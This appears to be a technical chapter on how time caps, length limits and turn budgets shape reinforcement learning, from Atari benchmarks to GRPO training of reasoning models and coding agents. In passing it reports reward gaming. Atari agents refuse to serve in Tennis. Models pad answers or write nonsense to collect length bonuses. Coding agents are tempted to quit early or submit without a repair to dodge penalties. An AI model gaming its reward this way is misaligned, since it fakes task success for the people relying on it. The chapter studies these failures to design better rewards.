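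Toromanoff and colleagues found that the median world record on this scale was about 4,400%, so in a typical game the record holder was about 44 times as far above random play as the tester. The original Rainbow's median of about 200% looked superhuman, but measured against the world records, the same scores had a median of 4.2%. When the team retrained Rainbow without the signal for lost lives, with all 18 joystick actions and with some random repetition of its moves, the median at 30 minutes fell further, to 2.61%.

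Video Pinball shows how misleading the old scale can be. The tester scored 17,668, barely more than the 15,721 of random play, while the record is over 89 million. Rainbow scored 656,572 after 30 minutes, which is about 33,000% of the way from random play to the tester's score, but only 0.7% of the way to the record.

In Tennis, an agent can beat the human baseline without playing. Random exploration loses many more points than it wins, so some agents learn never to serve, and the time cap ends the match with the score at 0. The human tester lost by 8.3 points on average and random play loses by 23.8, so a score of 0 counts as 154% of human performance.

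*Agent57* (2020) introduced the first agent to beat the usual baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. It needed about 100 billion frames of experience, which Fan converts into nearly 53 years of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reported the same result with 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

To measure whether an agent reached human level in every game, the Agent57 paper counted any score above the human baseline as 100%. This cap prevents a huge score in one game from hiding a failure in another, but it also gives no credit for improvement beyond the baseline. Fan points out that Agent57 led on this capped measure, while MuZero, an agent that plans ahead with a learned model, had a higher mean and median without the cap.

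The game itself can impose a ceiling too. *Agent57* reports a comparison in which four agents each averaged within two points of the human record of 999,999 on Seaquest. In Asterix, the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million, so an agent that plays almost perfectly can finish with a lower score than a weaker one that never reaches a million. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and recommend ignoring the large negative rewards it produces.

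### Stopping when the score stops

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a standard called SABER, which removes the time cap but ends an episode after 5 minutes without any reward. In practice, it also stops any game that reaches 100 hours. The same rules apply in training and testing, and only a real game over counts as the end of a game.

The stopping rule deals with an emulator fault that leaves BattleZone, and sometimes Yar's Revenge, running forever without any reward. An agent once acted at random for more than 20 hours without getting out of this state, and a single occurrence can ruin a whole training run.

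An agent can still keep an episode going under this rule by scoring a single point every few minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents in several games settled into a loop that brought small, steady rewards and never tried anything else. In Bank Heist, for example, the agent kept returning for the same bonus, which reappeared whenever the agent changed level. SABER doesn't stop such loops, because they bring in reward.

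Fan objects to removing the time cap and recommends setting it at 30 minutes. Without a cap, some games, such as Kangaroo, might never end because the agent can keep going round in circles. A cap also requires the agent to find a good strategy and score quickly with it, which Fan considers part of playing well.

Kangaroo is a weak example, at least for the agents in the 2019 study. Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN each had the same score after 5 minutes, after 30 minutes and without a limit, so their games apparently ended on their own. Atlantis is a better example, because without a cap both agents played forever and tied again, at an arbitrary value of 200%. Removing the cap therefore separates agents that can survive from those that can't, but it doesn't rank the survivors.

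Fan's proposal compares agents capped at 30 minutes with human records that took hours to set, so an agent could play better than any human at every moment and still fall short of the records. Fan also lists a score of about 3.8 million on Atlantis under a stated 30-minute cap for GDI, an agent that Fan helped to develop. Toromanoff and colleagues had dismissed an earlier claim of 2.3 million as almost certainly wrong because scoring that much in the time seemed impossible. Either GDI found a much faster way to score or the cap did not work as described.

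The better solution is to report scores at several time limits, as Toromanoff and colleagues did. This takes no extra training, since researchers can record the score at 5 and 30 minutes during a longer game. Short limits show how fast an agent scores, while long ones show how well it survives and are the only ones that allow a fair comparison with the records.

### Agents against the records

The 2019 results are now mainly of historical interest. Rainbow-IQN beat 4 of 58 records, and two years later Fan counted at least 35 of 57 records that the leading agents had not beaten. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported an agent that beat 24 records after a billion frames of training. Its average score was about 10,000% of the old human baseline, but it was below the record in 33 games.

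That appears to be the highest published count. Castro notes that many researchers now regard the benchmark as saturated, and recent papers have other aims. Lintunen and Machado reported the best results so far on ten especially hard games for agents that learn from a single stream of experience, but they still used a 30-minute limit and the old human baseline. The count of 24 therefore shows what one agent had achieved by 2023, and today's best methods might well beat more records if tested without a cap.

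## Length limits in training language models to reason

Language models that solve mathematical problems usually write out their reasoning before they give a final answer, and the reasoning can run to thousands of words. The training software stops any response that reaches a maximum length, often only to save computing time, as with the step limit for walking robots. A response that reaches the limit normally contains no final answer and scores as a failure, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point, so the limit affects what the model learns.

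### One answer as an episode

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the training in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the horizon is the maximum length of an answer. In most reasoning tasks, every step before the last has a reward of 0. At the end, a program called a checker compares the final answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token or reaches the length limit. Without discounting, the return equals the checker's score.

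The learning algorithm then needs a baseline, because a score of 1 means more on a hard question than on an easy one. PPO gets its baseline from a learned value estimate, which requires a second large network. Group-relative training avoids this by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them. In GRPO, the best-known algorithm of this kind, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

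where $R_i$ is its score, μ is the mean score of the G answers in the group, and σ is the standard deviation (std), or spread, of their scores. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the spread is about 0.43, so each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

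### A correct answer has to fit

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, write the limit τ directly into the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and no longer than } \tau \text{ tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a designer cuts off answers at τ tokens and sends them to the checker, the reward is almost the same as one that explicitly requires a correct answer within τ tokens. The designer may want the model to solve the problem, but the specified objective is to solve it within that limit.

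A length limit can change which method of reasoning scores best. Suppose a careful method gets 90% of problems right but finishes within 4,000 tokens only 40% of the time, while a quick method gets 60% right and always finishes. If length and correctness are unrelated, the careful method scores 0.36 and the quick one 0.60. If the limit is raised to 16,000 tokens and the careful method finishes 95% of the time, it scores about 0.86 and becomes the better choice.

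A length limit on the model's answers is a termination if users will face the same limit, and a truncation if it only saves computing time during training. GRPO has no value estimate to bootstrap from when an answer is truncated, so the designer has to decide how to treat the unfinished answer.

Treating an unfinished answer as a failure makes sense when most such answers were failing anyway. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cuts answers off on purpose. It adds up how far the model's chosen tokens depart from its most likely ones, and stops the answer when this total is high compared with the value estimate. It gives the stopped answer a failure penalty and does not bootstrap. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 46.3% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 45.3% for ordinary PPO, and used about 22% fewer tokens in training. With the same share of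 cuts made at random places, the score was 42.4%.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

Designers have used at least four treatments, which give these scores:

| Treatment | Right, within the limit | Wrong, within the limit | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus one | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Exclusion | 1 | −1 | Left out of the update |
| Graded penalty | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 | −2 |

An unfinished answer that scores zero earns the same reward as a wrong one, so the reward does not favour shorter answers on questions the model will get wrong anyway.

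In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) scored unfinished answers −1 because about 10% of their model's answers were abnormally long and repetitive. However, this score can reinforce wrong answers. If a group of eight contains one right answer, three wrong ones and four unfinished ones, the mean score is −0.375. The wrong answers score 0, which is above the mean, so they get an advantage of about 0.54 and training makes them more likely. Wrong answers get a positive advantage whenever unfinished answers outnumber right ones.

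Tan and colleagues also subtracted a length penalty from the reward for right answers, which could push a long right answer's reward below the group's mean. They fixed both problems by capping the advantage of wrong answers at zero and keeping the advantage of right answers positive. With the complete method, a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer fell from 7,591 to 4,656 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 71.1%. Plain GRPO reached 71.3% accuracy, but its answers averaged 7,263 tokens.

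*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, first left unfinished answers out of the training update, because penalising sound reasoning only for its length might teach the model that the reasoning was bad. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%.

Excluding an answer that runs out of tokens has the same effect as giving it an advantage of zero, whereas a wrong answer that finishes gets a negative advantage. On questions the model usually gets wrong, exclusion therefore slightly favours running out of tokens over finishing with a wrong answer.

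The team later added a graded penalty. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, an answer of length L gets its usual score of 1 or −1 plus

$$\begin{cases} 0 & L \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < L \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & L > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

For example, a right answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. Right answers score at least 0 and wrong ones at most −1, so a short wrong answer never scores higher than a long right one. The penalty can still give a short wrong answer a positive advantage when most of the group is unfinished, as the −1 rule can.

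The graded penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. The team added its changes one at a time, so each gain depends on the changes made before it. However, the two length rules together account for 9 of the 20 points between plain GRPO and the full recipe. *ReSPO* (2026) still uses the same kind of penalty, starting at 4,096 tokens and reaching −1 at the length limit.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

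GRPO also contains a length rule that nobody intended as a reward. After computing the advantage, it averages the update over each answer's tokens, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00025 if it has 4,000.

An unbiased update would apply the full −1 to every token, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Dividing by length gives each token in the 4,000-token answer a quarter of the weight of a token in the 1,000-token one. As a result, training discourages wrong answers less when they are long and encourages right answers more when they are short.

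Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this length bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, and argue that it may partly explain why the answers from DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew steadily longer during training. Many people had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. The team trained a small model with GRPO and with their own version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of by answer length. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had almost stopped improving, while under Dr. GRPO the growth levelled off and wrong answers were much shorter. The team also found division by answer length in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the PPO formula doesn't include it.

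*DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group's answers, so every token in a group has the same weight. This added only one point to its AIME score but made training more stable.

Removing the division also lets long answers make training noisier. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question and found that the noise in an answer's contribution to the update grew in proportion to its length. They propose weights proportional to 1/length that always add up to the same total, so that updates don't shrink as answers get longer. On CountDown, a number puzzle, a model trained with the DAPO recipe reached the same accuracy in 375 steps with these weights as in 1,000 without them.

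They call their method unbiased, but their proof assumes that an answer's length is unrelated to the direction of its update. That is doubtful if wrong answers tend to be longer. In the version with the least noise, a 4,000-token wrong answer still has a quarter of the weight of a 1,000-token one in the same group, so the bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues described remains. A constant divisor is therefore the better choice for a designer whose model gives ever longer wrong answers, despite some noise.

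### Dividing by the spread of the scores

The other divisor in GRPO is the spread of the group's scores. If k of G answers are right and scores are 0 or 1, the spread is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

For a group of eight, this gives:

| Right answers | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Spread σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No right answers | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
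| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | No wrong answers | 0 |

A lone failure among eight answers gets an advantage of −2.65, while a failure in an evenly split group gets −1. Questions that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore get extra weight, which Liu, Chen and colleagues call difficulty bias. With a length limit, the lone failure may be a sound answer that needed another 50 tokens. Dr. GRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

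Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with division by the spread, σ, the update from one group equals σ times the difference between the average directions favoured by its right and wrong answers. This factor is 0.50 for an evenly divided group and 0.33 for one with a lone failure. Without the division, the factor is σ², or 0.25 and 0.11 respectively. The division therefore narrows the relative difference between the two groups, but the evenly divided group still has more influence.

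Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards also changes what training maximises. For a question with success rate p, Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, maximises p, while GRPO with large groups maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. A small gain in p raises GRPO's objective by about 4.6 times the gain when p = 5%, but only by twice the gain when p = 50%. Leaving the division out therefore suits a designer who cares about the average success rate, while one who cares most about the hardest questions has some reason to keep it.

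Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 questions, each represented by a single adjustable success probability. On the quarter that started out hardest, GRPO reached an average success rate of 99% and Dr. GRPO 88%. Some of this difference may come from step size, since Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, which is never above 0.5, and so each update is at most half as large as it would be under GRPO. The simulation also had no language model, so it confirms the algebra but provides little evidence on whether real models would solve harder problems.

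### Groups with equal scores

If all the answers in a group have the same score, each score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. For an agent with success rate p, the probability of this is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

Bay and Yearick used solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers to the same question would have equal scores. With 64 answers per question, 17% of groups still would.

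A length limit lowers the success rate, which makes it more common for a group of sampled answers to provide no training signal. Suppose a model solves a question 40% of the time, but only a fifth of its right answers fit within the limit. With the limit, its success rate falls from 40% to 8%, and the chance that a group of eight answers provides no signal rises from about 2% to 51%. If none of the answers fit, the model can't learn anything from that question, even to write shorter answers.

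*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose scores are all equal and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. This raised its AIME score from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain in the recipe.

### Cutting answers by 70%

Earlier attempts to shorten reasoning with a strict limit had often made models less accurate, so researchers designed more complex length penalties. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, used the simplest rule, a score of zero for any answer over the limit, and argued that the learning algorithm was to blame for the lost accuracy. They trained two small reasoning models released by DeepSeek, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using a limit of 4,000 tokens. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the average answer became 77% shorter for the smaller model and 69% shorter for the larger. Accuracy rose slightly on every set.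 On AIME 2024, the larger model's accuracy went from 55.4% with an average of 13,241 tokens to 55.6% with 3,230.

The team from NVIDIA gives three reasons for the earlier losses:

- Strict limits make the scores within a group noisier, and dividing by the group's own spread passes this noise into the advantages. DLER divides by the spread over the whole batch.
- The models settled too early on a narrow range of answers. PPO and GRPO limit how much one update can change a token's probability, and this restriction mostly affected rare words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". DLER relaxes the upper limit on these changes.
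- At the start of training, about half the questions had 16 answers that all scored zero, mostly because they were too long. DLER replaces groups with equal scores, as *DAPO* does.

With only the first two changes, the model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although it could have used 4,000. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to the model overfitting to easy questions. Later in training, nearly 40% of questions had 16 right answers, which were usually short.

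This explanation is incomplete, because the model learns nothing from a group of 16 right answers, where every advantage is zero. More likely, the hard questions stopped contributing to training at the start, when none of their answers fitted within the limit. The remaining groups with both right and wrong answers would then have come from questions that a short answer could solve, and the model would have learned to keep its answers short on other questions too. Some gap between the average length and the limit is also sensible, since a model whose answers averaged 4,000 tokens would often exceed the limit.

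The effect of dynamic sampling supports this account. With it, answers first became much shorter, then gradually longer again as harder questions began to produce mixed groups. The finished model used the extra length mainly on harder problems, averaging 3,230 tokens on AIME and 1,634 on the easier MATH problems.

Zhao and colleagues provide further evidence that a plain length limit can be enough. They also removed the division by the group's spread, and trained the model only to imitate its own answers that were both correct and short. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer length fell from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%.

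Length limits can reduce accuracy. When Liu, Dong and colleagues applied their recipe to a stronger model with 8 billion parameters, using a 6,000-token limit, its answers became about 55% shorter, but its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the drop to the public training questions, which were too easy for this model. Adding the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled down, to the original model raised the score to 66.7% and kept most of the reduction in length.

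### Penalties that reward brevity alone

Many designers prefer a penalty that grows with length to a single cut-off. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compare two ways of combining a correctness score R with a brevity score S:

$$R_{\text{add}} = R + \lambda S \qquad\qquad R_{\text{mult}} = R \times S$$

With the additive form, a short wrong answer scores more than a long wrong one. If all the answers in a group are wrong, brevity is the only difference between them, and GRPO gives answer i the advantage

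$$A_i = \frac{\lambda S_i - \lambda\,\text{mean}(S)}{\lambda\,\text{std}(S)} = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)}$$

A designer may give the length term a tiny weight λ so that it can't outweigh correctness. But when every answer to a question is wrong, the rewards differ only in the length term, so dividing by their spread cancels λ and restores the term to full strength. The model is then trained to stop early on questions from which it would otherwise learn nothing.

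With the multiplicative form, wrong answers score 0 whatever their length, so brevity helps only if the answer is right. Li, Lou and colleagues used

$$S_i = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell_i / \bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length and α sets the strength. If α is 0.5, a right answer of average length scores 0.67 and one twice as long scores 0.5. Because the comparison is with other answers to the same question, hard questions automatically get more room.

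Additive training quickly shortened the answers and lowered the correctness score at every λ tested, while multiplicative training kept improving the score. On AIME 2024, the multiplicative method scored 44.0% with 8,760 tokens, while plain GRPO scored 41.0% with 12,885. An earlier truncation method scored 32.5% with a 4,000-token limit and 34.8% with an 8,000-token limit.

This seems to contradict Liu, Dong and colleagues, who tried several penalties with their DLER recipe and found that the choice of penalty only moved the model along the same trade-off between accuracy and length. The two findings may be compatible, because DLER divides by the spread of rewards across the whole batch, so a small length term stays small even in a group of wrong answers. Li, Lou and colleagues did not test truncation with DLER's changes, so their low scores for truncation don't refute the recipe. With ordinary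 GRPO, the multiplicative form is the safer choice.

### When the reward favours long answers

The same mistake with the opposite sign produces endless text. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used human-labelled examples to train a 7-billion-parameter model to make yes-or-no judgements for Netflix, such as whether a user's query is sensitive. When they rewarded only correct labels, the model wrote less and less reasoning and its judgements got worse. They then tried three ways of rewarding longer reasoning. The results below are for judging whether queries are sensitive, with accuracy measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that here gives both labels equal weight.

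| Reward | F1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.805 | About 300 |
| Right label only | 0.749 | About 170 |
| Plus a bonus for every token | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Plus a penalty for falling short of a target length | 0.760 | About 990 |
| Plus a bonus per token, for right answers below the target length | 0.851 | About 980 |

With the unconditional bonus, the model wrote repetitive nonsense until it reached the context limit, the most text it could handle at once. As with a survival bonus for a walking robot, the reward for extra steps outweighed the reward for doing the task. A bonus of 0.00013 per token is enough to make a wrong answer of 8,192 tokens score higher than a right one of 300.

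Setting a target length stopped the endless text, but the model padded its answers with coherent, useless sentences and then guessed. Only the last reward made the extra reasoning useful, because a wrong answer of any length got no bonus. Multiplying brevity by correctness is the same remedy. The bonus also disappears once an answer reaches the target, so the best length is just below it.

### How long an answer should be

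Shorter answers use less compute and can also be more accurate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths and otherwise matching settings. In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. One 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when trained with a penalty, with answers of about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5% when trained without one, with answers averaging over 12,000 tokens. The pattern was weaker in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose unpenalised version did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better.

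Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each question and checked whether the most common one was right. As reasoning got longer, the most common answer continued to be right more often, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. A larger share of individual answers also differed from the most common one.

The best length therefore depends on how people will use the model. If they take one answer per question, a medium length is best. If they sample many answers and take the most common, longer reasoning can be worth the extra time, although shorter answers allow more samples in the same time. The 1.5-billion-parameter DLER model generated 128 answers to an AIME question in 52 seconds on average, while the original model needed 59 seconds for one. For 80% of the questions, at least one of the 128 answers was right, but a user needs a way to recognise which one.

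## Turn budgets, stop rules and discounting in training language-model agents

A language model that repairs a bug in a software project has to read files, run commands and edit code. For each action, it writes a message with a tool call, such as a shell command, and the surrounding software runs the command and returns the output. Each exchange is a turn, and an episode can last a hundred turns. The episode ends when the agent submits its work, writes something the software can't accept, or runs out of its budget of turns, tokens or time. The designer has to decide what reward to give for each ending.

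### What each ending earns

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, give an unusually complete list of such rules. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to fix bugs, allowing at most 100 turns and 131,072 tokens per run. The project's tests decide the reward, which is 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise, but some endings override the tests:

| How the run ends | Reward |
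|---|---|
| The agent submits its work normally | 1 or 0, from the tests |
| It runs out of turns, total tokens, context or time | From the tests, so 0 for an unfinished repair |
| It writes a malformed tool call or leaves its reasoning empty | −1 |
| It submits with the wrong command | −1 |
| A single response hits its own limit and breaks off midway | −1 |

Liu and colleagues score a malformed tool call below a real attempt that fails, because the malformed call gives no evidence of whether the model could have fixed the bug. A run that uses up its turns is a real attempt, and they argue that penalising it further would discourage exploration.

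They used these values only in their later experiments, on 7,500 curated tasks. In the earlier experiments, on a pool of 160 tasks and on 3,606 tasks from the public collection R2E-Gym, invalid and exhausted runs both scored 0.

### When breaking off is cheap

The choice between 0 and −1 matters most if the designer also penalises length, according to *Arctic-SWE*. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 (an invented figure) times the share of the turn budget used. An agent that quits after 2 of 100 turns then loses 0.01, while one that keeps trying but fails after all 100 loses 0.5.

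| Outcome | Turns | Score if invalid runs get 0 | Score if invalid runs get −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Tries and fails | 100 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Writes a malformed call | 2 | −0.01 | −1.01 |
| Submits without a repair | 2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

If invalid runs score 0, trying to fix bugs scores better on average than writing a malformed call only when the agent fixes more than about 41% of them. The wolf that learned to crash into a boulder had the same incentive to end the episode early. In a group of eight runs where seven try and fail and one makes a malformed call, the malformed call scores 0.43 above the group average, so training makes it more likely.

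A score of −1 removes that loophole but not the one in the last row, where an agent can submit after two turns without repairing anything and lose only 0.01. Penalising length only when the run succeeds removes both, just as multiplying brevity by correctness did for reasoning models. FrogNano, another coding agent with 4 billion parameters, was trained with a penalty of this kind.

Liu and colleagues tried length penalties on the R2E-Gym tasks, where invalid runs scored 0. With a penalty on turns and input tokens, the model reached 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing, after 250 updates, then fell to 20.3% by update 350. With output tokens penalised as well, it had fallen to 8.4% by update 500. The model learning to end runs early to avoid the penalty would explain these drops, but so would other kinds of instability. An earlier configuration with a penalty scaled within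 each group still scored 61.4% at update 500, so length penalties don't always lead to such a drop.

The main runs had no length penalty, and Liu and colleagues say that scoring invalid runs −1 had almost no effect there. The rule can still matter in groups without a success. If seven attempts are valid but fail and one is invalid, the invalid one gets an advantage of −0.875 and the others get 0.125 each. If invalid runs scored 0, all eight would tie and the model would learn nothing from them. Groups without a success are common. Early in the R2E-Gym training, they contained 35% of attempts.

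### Rewarding runs that contain invalid turns

The software around an agent often helps it recover from mistakes. When the model writes a malformed tool call, the software may return a hint and let the run continue. If the run then succeeds, training reinforces every turn in it, including the one with the malformed call.

To see what this does over a long training run, Liu and colleagues trained their smaller model repeatedly on 160 tasks that it could already solve at least once in four attempts. A sound training recipe should produce a model that solves nearly all of them. They began with public recipes from two training libraries, Prime-RL and SkyRL, both of which let runs with invalid turns earn the full reward. The success rate climbed to about 70% with each recipe. Training with the Prime-RL recipe collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. With the SkyRL recipe, the success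 rate dropped to 36.2% when the share of runs ending in a submission fell from 96% to 61%, but it recovered within two updates.

| Recipe | Result on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| Prime-RL, invalid turns go unpenalised | About 70%, collapsed by pass 11 |
| Run ends with 0 at an invalid tool call | 74.5%, began to collapse at pass 42 |
| Same, but also checks the raw text | About 80%, with a peak of 87.3% and no collapse |
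| Same, with repairs to the training system | 95.8% over passes 200 to 230 |

Ending the run at an invalid tool call did not catch every malformed turn, because a program called a parser had already tidied up the model's text before the check. Liu and colleagues tested 13 malformed turns, and their own check accepted 6 of them. The public training frameworks they examined still ran a command for most of the 13. For example, when a call contained the same parameter twice, several parsers kept the last value, so a command that deletes a folder ran even though the first value was a command to list files. A check on the raw text rejected all 13.

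The repairs to the training system made the software that generates the attempts agree more closely with the software that learns from them. The Prime-RL recipe and the recipe that checked only the parsed calls still collapsed with these repairs and the old reward rules, so the reward rules mattered in their own right. But the SkyRL recipe's quick recovery suggests that rewarding invalid turns doesn't always ruin a training run. SkyRL pauses training while the model generates new attempts, so it always learns from the current model's behaviour, whereas Prime-RL may learn from attempts that are several updates old.

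When an agent learns from old attempts, a limit on their age can also act as a hidden time limit. Arctic-SWE discards a whole group of attempts once it is too many updates old, and a group is complete only when its slowest attempt has finished, so one slow attempt can cause the whole group to be discarded. In one run, the system discarded 27 attempts per update because work was shared unevenly between processors. Assigning work by load cut this to 0.8. Slow tasks can therefore disappear from training even though no stop rule excludes them, and this can go unnoticed unless someone checks how many attempts are discarded.

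### A training reward that missed a decline

In the runs on curated tasks, Liu and colleagues retired a task once all eight attempts in a group had solved it. To keep the average reward comparable over time, they counted each retired task as a reward of 1 from then on. Between updates 250 and 450, the smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 13.4% in relative terms, while this adjusted reward fell by only 3.4%.

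When the retired tasks were tested again, the smaller model averaged about 0.95 on them at update 350 and 0.85 at update 500, so it was forgetting tasks it no longer trained on. The larger model stayed close to 0.97.

Part of the smaller model's drop came from the −1 rule. On the R2E-Gym tasks, malformed and broken-off runs rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. If all 25 extra runs would otherwise have succeeded, they account for about 0.04 of the 0.10 drop. An average reward that includes scores of −1 therefore differs from the success rate, and a designer should report both.

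### Paying for progress turn by turn

Under Arctic-SWE's rules, a half-finished repair gets the same reward as no repair. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reward partial progress instead. They trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications that uses executable checks to determine whether a task is complete. In their example, a user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and the Gym and Work alarms switched off, which gives three checks.

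ProCredit runs the checks after every turn. If Φ is the fraction of checks passed, turn t earns

$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with c = 0.5. An agent that moves the wake-up alarm and switches off Gym earns 0.167 for each. If it then declares the task complete, it scores 0.333 in total, while an agent that only reads the list of alarms scores 0. One that passes all three checks gets 0.5 for progress and 1 for success, or 1.5. Undoing a correct change costs what it earned.

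This is potential-based shaping, except that the last state keeps its potential. Ma and colleagues keep it because setting it to zero would make all failed attempts score the same again. Every success still scores at least 1 more than any failure on the same task, but an agent that can't be sure of succeeding may settle for partial progress. For example, passing two of three checks for certain has a higher expected score than an attempt that ends in either full success or no progress, if the chance of success is below 22%.

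The method also gives each turn its own credit, based on the reward from that turn to the end of the run. In the failed alarm attempt, that reward is 0.333 for moving the wake-up alarm, 0.167 for switching off Gym and 0 for declaring the task complete too early. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 71.5% of AppWorld's standard test tasks, compared with 66.3% under ordinary GRPO, the group-relative method from the previous section. Adding the final progress to each attempt's score, without separate credit for turns, gave 65.4%.

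### How discounting taxes length

Crediting each turn with the reward still to come raises the question of whether to discount that reward. Ma and colleagues prove that doing so taxes every extra turn. Take a turn p, and let D be the discounted value, seen from some turn t no later than p, of all rewards that arrive after p. The return from turn t is then

$$G_t = (\text{rewards up to turn } p) + D$$

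Now insert a turn after p that changes nothing, such as a look at a file. Every later reward arrives one turn later, so γ multiplies it once more and D becomes γD. The return falls by

$$D - \gamma D = (1-\gamma)\,D$$

Each extra turn reduces the value of later rewards by 5% when the discount factor γ is 0.95, and not at all when γ is 1. The 5% reduction is the same whether the agent wasted the turn or used it to check its work.

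Discounting quickly shrinks the value of a delayed success. At γ = 0.95, a success 10 turns away is worth 0.60 of an immediate one, and a success 20 turns away is worth 0.36. Ten extra turns of checking are therefore worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by about two-thirds of its current value. If an agent already succeeds 60% of the time, the extra turns wouldn't be worthwhile even if they made success certain.

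Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each value of γ, three times each. These are the shares of test tasks they completed:

| Parameters | GRPO | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 72.8% | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 75.0% | 65.1% | 78.7% |

At the two larger sizes, the loss from discounting exceeded ProCredit's gain over GRPO. The 3-point difference at the smallest size is less certain, because the discounted runs varied by about that much. GiGPO, which also credits individual steps, showed the same pattern. When Ma and colleagues removed its discounting, its completion rate rose from 57.0% to 74.4% at the largest size and hardly changed at the smallest.

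With discounting, the agents' runs were 9% shorter than GRPO's at 4 billion parameters and 20% shorter at 9 billion. Without it, they were about as long as GRPO's. The next table compares the two ProCredit versions on tasks that Ma and colleagues grouped by how often GRPO solved them.

| Parameters and difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
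| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

The larger model lost almost 7 points on easy tasks, although Ma and colleagues write that success on these tasks hardly changed. Their description is true of the smaller model. The larger model lost the most points on medium tasks and about half of its successes on hard ones.

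The pressure to be brief is easiest to see in groups where every attempt succeeds. Those attempts have equal total scores, so only the credit for individual turns distinguishes them. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90% of such groups. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the share fell to 5–16%.

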